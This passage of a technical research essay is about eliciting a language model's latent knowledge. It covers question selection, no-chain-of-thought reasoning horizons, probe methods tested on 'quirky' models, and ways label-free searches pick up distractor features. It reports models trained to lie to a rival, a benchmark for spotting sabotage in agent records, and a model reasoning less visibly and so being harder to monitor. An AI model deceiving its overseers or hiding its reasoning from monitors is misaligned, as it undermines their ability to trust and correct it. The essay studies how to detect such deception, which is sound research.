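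Such puzzles are also a problem for contrast pairs. "Advocaat" is hard to find, but any Dutch speaker can see that it fits once they read it in the text. The human-answer feature would then probably be right too, and most of the 10% would disappear. A usable question has to stay hard for people even when they see the answer, as the question about the two reviews does.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, narrowed about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, down to 500. The selected questions were at least two years old, had attracted many readers and votes, and seemed hard but answerable. Several models tried to answer them, and other models automatically checked the answers and passed those to 144 questions. Experts or the original askers reviewed 91 of these and accepted 10, six of them in mathematics. The rejected answers often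 cited references that don't exist.

People accepted a model's answer to 10 of the 500 questions, or 2%. If the 53 unreviewed answers are right as often as the reviewed ones, the total is about 16, or 3%. The automatic check also rejects correct answers, and on exam questions with known answers it passed only 34% of the correct ones. If it passed the same share here, the models may have solved about 46 questions, or 9%.

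The humans in this study are people who happened to see a question and didn't answer it, and many of them may never have tried. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have solved a question elsewhere. The result also covers only models from 2025 and 500 carefully selected questions, so we can infer very little from it about the other 3 million.

### How much reasoning fits into a single pass

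The Dutch puzzles mostly test whether a model can recall a word and see that it fits. The largest study of reasoning without written steps is *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and 18 colleagues. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The study extends research from December 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the 18.

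They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning. For each model, the researchers estimated how the chance of a right answer depends on t, the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper:

P(right) = σ(α − β · log t)

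Here σ is the same S-shaped function that CCS uses, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which this chance is one half, so log t = α/β.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon is about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days on programming tasks where models could reason in writing. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends have diverged since GPT-4 because most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

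Human times are the weakest part of the data. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others, but for the rest they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times from examples. When they used only questions with measured times, the doubling time hardly changed (349 days), but the interval widened to 166–1,883 days.

As a check that doesn't depend on how long humans take, they also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, needed to solve a question in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubles every 437 days across models.

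Another problem is that some of the questions test recall of memorised facts, and time is a poor measure of difficulty for these. Naming a country's capital takes two seconds for someone who knows it, but anyone else may never get it without looking it up. The researchers think the result still reflects reasoning well, though imperfectly, since many of the questions need a lot of it.

The horizon is also probably too low, because a model that normally reasons in writing may do worse when forced to answer at once. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition maths problems right when it answered immediately, and 51% when a string such as "Filler: 1 2 3" came before the answer.

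### Why the overlap depends on how long people have

These results suggest that in a single pass, models mostly do reasoning that a patient person could also do. GPT-5.5 gets half of the questions that take people about three minutes right. Hardly anyone could solve these in ten seconds, so perhaps half are usable with that limit, but almost none are if people get an hour. As with the factoring questions, a ten-second limit helps only if the human-answer feature represents someone in a hurry.

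The method partly guarantees this conclusion. A question that no human can solve has no human solving time, so the study couldn't show that models answer such questions. But the comparison with o3-mini also supports it. Ward and colleagues dropped every question that o3-mini couldn't solve with reasoning, and they report that the other models rarely solved the dropped questions without reasoning. If a small model can write out a solution in a few thousand tokens, a person with enough time can probably follow the same steps.

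*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task, in which each step needs the result of the one before, into a few tokens. This theoretical limit applies even if the model reads filler text, which adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. The gain for Opus 4.5 doesn't contradict this, because easy competition problems may involve a lot of work that can be done in parallel.

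Some tasks that take people a long time are not serial, though. In the study's main analysis, all the tasks that take people more than half an hour seem to come from a test of spotting sabotage in records of AI agents' work. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on this test but badly on questions that take people five minutes. A person needs an hour mainly because the record is long, while a model can process all of it at once. Questions with long texts and many weak clues may therefore be usable well beyond the three-minute horizon.

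### Comparing kinds of question

The best evidence varies in quality by kind of question. For recall, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that systems based on language models correctly answered over 90% of the questions in a Japanese quiz competition, far more than people did. But GPT-4o often answered "torch" to one question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern". The Dutch puzzles are more useful for the table below because we have results for people and models on the same items.

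OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems. The people who wrote these problems know the answers, so the problems don't count as questions that humans can't answer. They show only how capable a model is when it can reason at length.

In the table, "measured" means an entry comes from a test or a count, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence. Every entry in the last column is inferred.

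| Kind of question | Model | Humans | Check | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in a single pass | GPT-5.5 gets half of the three-minute questions right (measured) | Solve them in three minutes (partly measured, partly inferred) | Benchmark answer keys (reliability inferred) | Large if people have seconds, almost none if they have an hour |
| Recall of words and their meanings | GPT-5.6 Sol solves 69.9% without reasoning (measured) | 54.0% (measured) | The puzzle writers' key, with seven alternative answers added later (measured) | Almost none if people can look things up or see the answer |
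| Patterns in recorded texts | About 80% on pairs of bloggers (measured) | About 60% (measured) | Bloggers' own statements (reliability inferred) | Probably the largest for a single pass |
| Forecasting | About equal to professionals after search and reasoning (measured); lower in a single pass (inferred) | Professionals about equal to the best bots (measured) | The event (reliability inferred) | Little or none if the humans are professionals |
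| Research mathematics after long reasoning | GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4 (measured) | Failed for decades to solve some problems that AI solved (measured), but often guess the answer (inferred) | Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results (measured) | Large for details of new results, but probably almost none in a single pass |

None of these rows gives the share of questions that are usable. Calculating it would require a random sample from the source and a measure of how often the model was right and people were wrong on the same question. Even for the bloggers, where the model's accuracy was 80% and the readers' was 60%, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. After correcting for lucky guesses, those accuracies correspond to knowing 60% and 20% of the answers. The share is 40% if the model knows every answer the readers know, and 60% if they know none of the same answers.

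The blogger task still seems the best place to start for a single pass. The figures come from older Llama models, so a late-2026 model might do better, but it might also simulate better readers.

### How the overlap changes

A better model can add questions to the overlap that neither humans nor earlier models could answer. The Dutch puzzles show this because the human answers stay the same. GPT-4o, from November 2024, solved 31.8% of the 43 puzzles that no speaker solved, and those it solved make up about 7% of all the puzzles. Sol, from July 2026, raised that share to 10% without reasoning. The difference is about six puzzles, so some of it could be luck.

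Ward and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. At one doubling a year, the models of late 2026 would have a horizon of three or four minutes. People might then need a few more minutes than they do now to solve the questions the model can solve, but someone with an afternoon would still solve nearly all of them.

Progress could be faster if developers change model architectures. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does lower perplexity (better text prediction). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between this ability and perplexity, and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.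 Such a model passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps in a row before its first output token.

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, which worries them because it makes the model harder to monitor. For our purpose it would help, because more answers would be in the activations before the model writes anything. Nobody has published a time horizon for Astra on the same benchmarks, so it is unclear how much difference the loops make.

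Questions also leave the overlap once their answers are public, as has happened with the Dutch puzzles. Nie and colleagues plan to replace questions once someone has solved them, and they have more than 7,000 others in reserve. People also answer more questions correctly with AI tools, so the same group may do better next year unless the test forbids such tools.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model learns to answer 20 of the pairs of reviews that neither humans nor models could judge before, while a historian publishes the reviewers' names for 25 of the 60 usable pairs. The overlap then has 60 + 20 − 25 = 55 pairs. Its size has hardly changed, but more than a third of its pairs are new, and last year's list includes 25 that no longer work.

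The number of such questions could change most in forecasting, because the best bots have only just matched professional forecasters. If they pull ahead, they will answer some questions about the future better than even professionals do, and every answer can be checked against the outcome. That lead might still disappear if the models had to answer in a single pass, without search or written reasoning.

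## Testing whether the chosen questions pick out the right feature

A set of usable questions can still select the wrong candidate. The search may have missed the belief feature, or some third candidate may match the labels just as well. We probably wouldn't notice this on the model we care about, because we have no independent way to find out what it believes. But we can test the whole procedure on a model trained to have two known answers to every question.

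### Models that make known mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. If the prompt contains the name Alice, a quirky model answers correctly. If it contains Bob, the model makes systematic mistakes, which follow a different rule in each dataset.

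| Dataset | Question | Bob's answer depends on | Harder if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city | The city is small |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether it is in the Eastern Hemisphere | The city is small |
| Population | Do more than 30,000 people live in this city? | Whether its country is among the ten most populous | The city is small |
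| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Whether the first name is right | The book has few reader ratings |
| Science | Is this the answer to the question? | Whether the accompanying text contains it | Other models predict the answer poorly |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | Other models predict the answer poorly |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second has a word such as "not" | Other models predict the answer poorly |
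| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, addition modulo 113 | Is this result right? | Whether it equals the right result with the first digit raised by one | The numbers are large |

The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to detect either. If it learned to detect the model's output, it would give Bob's answers in the test. The measure of success is

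share of the gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Probing method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
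| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Main direction of variation between the texts of a pair (CRC) | 66% | 54% |

CCS and CRC use labels only to decide which end means "true". The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor AUC of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.89, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85. On hard questions, the best method reached 0.79. So these models still contain much of the correct answer in a readable form even when they output a wrong one.

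This depends on the layer. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore tested each layer's probe on prompts like those it was trained on, and used the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance.

The label-free methods CCS and CRC did worse on Bob's hard questions when the researchers gave them all the unlabelled questions, including the hard ones, than when they gave them only Alice's easy ones. The share of the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for CRC. This is a problem because the search probably needs hard questions to separate the belief feature from the human-answer feature. A rehearsal should therefore test whether the search has to return several candidates, with labels used to choose among them.

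### Rehearsing the choice with few labels

In the rehearsal, the correct answer stands in for what the model believes, and Bob's answer stands in for what a human would say.

1. Pick a dataset on which the model really gives Bob's answers when his name appears. Mallen and colleagues found that the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors, so those two are best left out.
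2. Run the search on unlabelled questions, some with Alice and some with Bob, and keep every candidate.
3. Train two reference probes with thousands of labels, one on the correct answers and one on Bob's. Use them only to judge the result.
4. Draw as many labelled questions as we plan to use on the real model, and choose a candidate by the rule we plan to use there.
5. Score the winner on new, hard questions in Bob's prompts, counting only those where Bob's answer is wrong.
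6. Repeat all this with other questions, starting values, datasets and models.

We can also use the reference probes to calculate how often the choice should succeed. If one probe is right on 80% of the questions and the other on 60%, we should be able to pick the better one 99% of the time with about 55 labels. A success rate of 85% would mean that the calculation is wrong somewhere, perhaps because the errors cluster by subject.

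| What goes wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The winner gives correct answers with Alice and Bob's answers with Bob | It represents what the model is about to say |
| The winner gives Bob's answers with both names | The labelled questions rarely separated the two answers |
| The winner is much less accurate than the reference probe for correct answers | The search didn't return the belief feature |
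| The winner is right on easy questions and guesses on hard ones | The model doesn't know the hard answers, or the winner tracks something that matches truth only on easy questions |
| Each new draw of questions gives a different winner | There are too few labels, or the candidates are almost equally accurate |

Excluding the capitals and authors datasets leaves 80 quirky models. Even if the procedure chose correctly on all 80, its true failure rate could be almost 4%. It could be higher, because models trained on the same dataset are likely to fail together. If we count each of the ten remaining datasets as one trial, the failure rate could be up to about 26% even if the procedure chose correctly every time.

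A real human-answer feature may also be harder to deal with than Bob. Bob follows one simple rule, and his name in the prompt shows when it applies. A model that has learned from billions of pages represents many kinds of people, often without names. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural circuitry, and that Bob's knowledge had little else to compete with for space. Passing the rehearsal is therefore only moderate evidence that the method will work on another model, although failing it is still a good reason to stop.

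### When the search finds something else

Label-free searches had failed in a simpler way in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews and asked whether each was positive. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then ran CCS from 50 random starting values. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, while many of the probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

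A CCS probe's answer can depend only on the last word of the text, even though both texts of a contrast pair end in the same word and CCS needs them to have opposite values. The probe can give a high value to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana", and a low value to the other two combinations. The two texts of each pair then get opposite values, and the word determines which one is high.

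In a second experiment, the prompts said that Alice was an expert on reviews and included a random opinion of hers, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." CCS and two other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment badly. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the text matched, rather than anyone's opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

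Testing the probes against trusted labels would have shown that both kinds were right about the reviews only half the time. But this test can't supply a better probe if none is among the candidates. A probe trained with labels could identify the reviews' sentiment from the activations, so the information was still there.

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests with more natural distractors. They showed Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a school maths problem and asked whether the first was more correct. When they added to the prompt that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, they asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, but most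 methods' answers matched whether a comment was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit.

They also tested unbalanced training sets, using sequences of ten computer commands that were either safe or malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, almost every method had an AUC of 0.75 or less. The exception was a probe trained only on easy, labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its AUC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

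Imbalance can harm CCS because of its normalisation step. If the correct answer is always "yes", every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS did much worse on maths problems when all the solutions in its training set were correct, but surprisingly, it did about as well as usual, or better, when they were all wrong.

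Real question sets can easily be unbalanced. For example, most pairs of reviews in a magazine are by different people. We can use the payment book to put equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs into the search. This is better than balancing the answers by asking "Did different people write these?" half the time, because the wording would then give most of the answers away.

Questions with no factual answer caused a different problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that some label-free methods learned to separate maths from politics when the training set contained both. One prompting method marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

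Canavan and colleagues tried to steer the search with easy labels. They added a loss on easy labelled statements to the CCS loss. They also combined up to 256 probes, in some versions giving more weight to those that did well on the easy statements. These methods sometimes helped, but none worked reliably across the tests. Easy labels can rule out a feature that tracks punctuation, but not one that tracks what a human would answer.

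### The bias towards what the model says

The way we select questions can also spoil a good list of candidates. If we keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, a feature for what the model is about to say (an output feature) gets a perfect score and can beat the belief feature.

Suppose we have 100 verified questions, and the belief feature is right on 85, the output feature is right on 80, and both are right on 75.

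| Questions used | Only the belief feature is right | Only the output feature is right |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 5 |
| The 80 that the model answered correctly | 0 | 5 |

The belief feature leads 10 to 5 across all the questions, but the output feature leads 5 to 0 across the selected ones. Selecting more questions the same way would only make us more certain of the wrong feature.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an extreme case of this confusion. Its models learned to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally can't distinguish the true value from the answer the model is supposed to give. For a 9-billion-parameter model that always lied to the rival, this probe had an AUC of 0.006 on those lies, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but instead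 of 350 labelled examples it needed about 700, half of them from conversations with the rival. The prompt states the bit, so this probe may just have read a copy of it.

The confusion also arises when the model hasn't been trained to deceive. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied answers whose correctness the model confidently misjudged. Directions derived from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This may be acceptable for our purpose, since a belief feature should follow the model's honest mistakes. But the model's judgement of its own answer may differ from what it believes, so we can't tell from these cases whether the directions represent its judgement or its belief.

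The remedy is again to test the model on one batch of questions and choose between the two features using a second, unfiltered batch, though this takes more questions. With the numbers in the table, each question gives 0.05 bits, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 133 questions. Only the 20 or so questions where the features disagree need a trusted label.

A more efficient way is to make the model say something false, for example by prompting it to mislead a rival in a game. We can use easy questions for this, because we only need to know whether a candidate feature matches the correct answer or the model's output. If the model lies on 90% of them and the belief feature is right on 95%, one label gives 6.3 bits of evidence on average. After discarding the output feature, we can use hard questions in an ordinary prompt to separate the belief feature from the human-answer feature.

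This shortcut also assumes that the belief feature keeps its direction while the model lies. It mostly did in the middle layers of the quirky models, but in the "opposite day" conversations described earlier, a truth direction reversed after a few exchanges. If that happens here, the shortcut will discard the right candidate, so it is safer to keep the lying prompt short and confirm the result with some unfiltered questions in an ordinary prompt.

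### Auditing the winner

Before trusting the winning feature, we should test it on questions from a source we didn't use to choose it. If we chose it with pairs of reviews, we could test it on the results of recent experiments. A feature for similarity of style might do well on the reviews, but we would have no reason to expect it to do well on the experiments.

If the winner fails this test, we may not know why. It may still be the belief feature for reviews, though we couldn't use it for anything else. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on separate tasks had little in common and didn't generalise reliably, and concluded that models probably represent truth differently for different tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reported the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B, where probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad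 set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

We should test the direction we chose without retraining it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 versions of a prompt. On conversations with the rival, a new probe trained for each version had an AUC anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the version with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on conversations with the ally, so testing them there wouldn't have revealed the difference. But a fixed direction can fail on a new task. One that worked when the prompt stated the bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, even though new probes could still read the bit perfectly.

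As another check, we can shuffle the verified answers among the questions at random, rerun the entire selection process, including the step that decides which end means "true", and record the winner's score. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what the best candidate scores by luck alone. The real winner should beat at least 990 of these scores. If the questions come from several subjects, we should shuffle only within each subject. Otherwise a candidate could pass just by detecting the subject, for example if cookery reviews are usually by the same person.

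Applying the selection procedure to random directions also helps. Mallen and colleagues scored ten million of them, using labels only to decide which end of each direction meant "true", and found that reasonable scores were fairly common. But neither test can detect a wrong feature that matches the correct answers on our questions.

To test whether our questions pick out the belief feature, we can deliberately plant a rival. We add a professor's opinion to each prompt, as Canavan and colleagues did, and set how often it is right. We then check that the search returns a candidate for the professor's opinion and that our labels reject it. If the search never returns one, we learn nothing about the labels. If the belief feature is right 80% of the time and the professor 50%, about 11 questions are enough to reject the professor's opinion. If the professor is right 75% of the time, we need about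 320. By varying the professor's accuracy, we can estimate how accurate a real rival could be before our question set would fail to reject it.

One rival feature that we don't have to plant is how plausible a statement sounds. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In the paper's experiments, though, the direction separating falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods was almost at right angles to the truth direction. Questions with surprising correct answers are a good test for this rival, as long as the set contains an equal number with unsurprising correct answers.

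All these audits use up verified questions. Someone with 100 of them might use 50 to choose a candidate and keep the rest for the audits. If that candidate fails and we then pick another because it passes, we have used the audit questions to choose the new candidate, and we need new ones to audit it.

### What perfect feedback cannot guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (June 2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This theorem might seem to rule out the whole approach.

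The proof is a formal version of the vault problem, in which the direct translator and the human simulator become two goals that an agent could acquire. Let D be the agent's answer, Y the truth and E what the evaluator believes. In simplified form, the goals are

U = 1 if D = Y, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, E always equals Y, so both goals reward the same answers. But an agent that pursues Ũ will repeat any mistake the evaluator makes later. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator also makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that maximises its reward will learn to repeat them.

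The theorem assumes that, for all the developers know, the training strategy could produce any of the agents that perform equally well in training, and its conclusion follows quickly from this assumption. Real training methods are biased towards some solutions, such as simpler ones, and the theorem doesn't give a probability that training will produce the wrong agent. It does show that something other than behaviour in training must determine which of these agents training produces.

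This premise doesn't cover choosing among internal features, because we look inside a model that already exists, and two features can differ in its activations even when its outputs are the same. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. We also choose questions that people get wrong or don't know the answer to, so E and Y differ as long as E stands for those people. On those questions, a trusted label separates the two features.

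The same worry applies if E is whoever checked the answers, because labels from the payment book can't rule out a feature for what the book records. Mallen and colleagues mention a similar possibility for a whole model, whose answers might come from a process that differs from the truth only on questions nobody can supervise.

We can make such a rival less likely by taking labels from unrelated sources, such as archives, experiments and formal proofs. A single rival feature would then have to predict what each source would show, which is more complicated to represent than whether a statement is true. This argument assumes that the model is more likely to have learned the simpler feature, and no label can confirm that. If the magazine paid one of its reviewers under a false name and nobody ever found out, the belief feature might indicate that the same person wrote both while its rival matched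 the book, and we couldn't tell which feature we had chosen.
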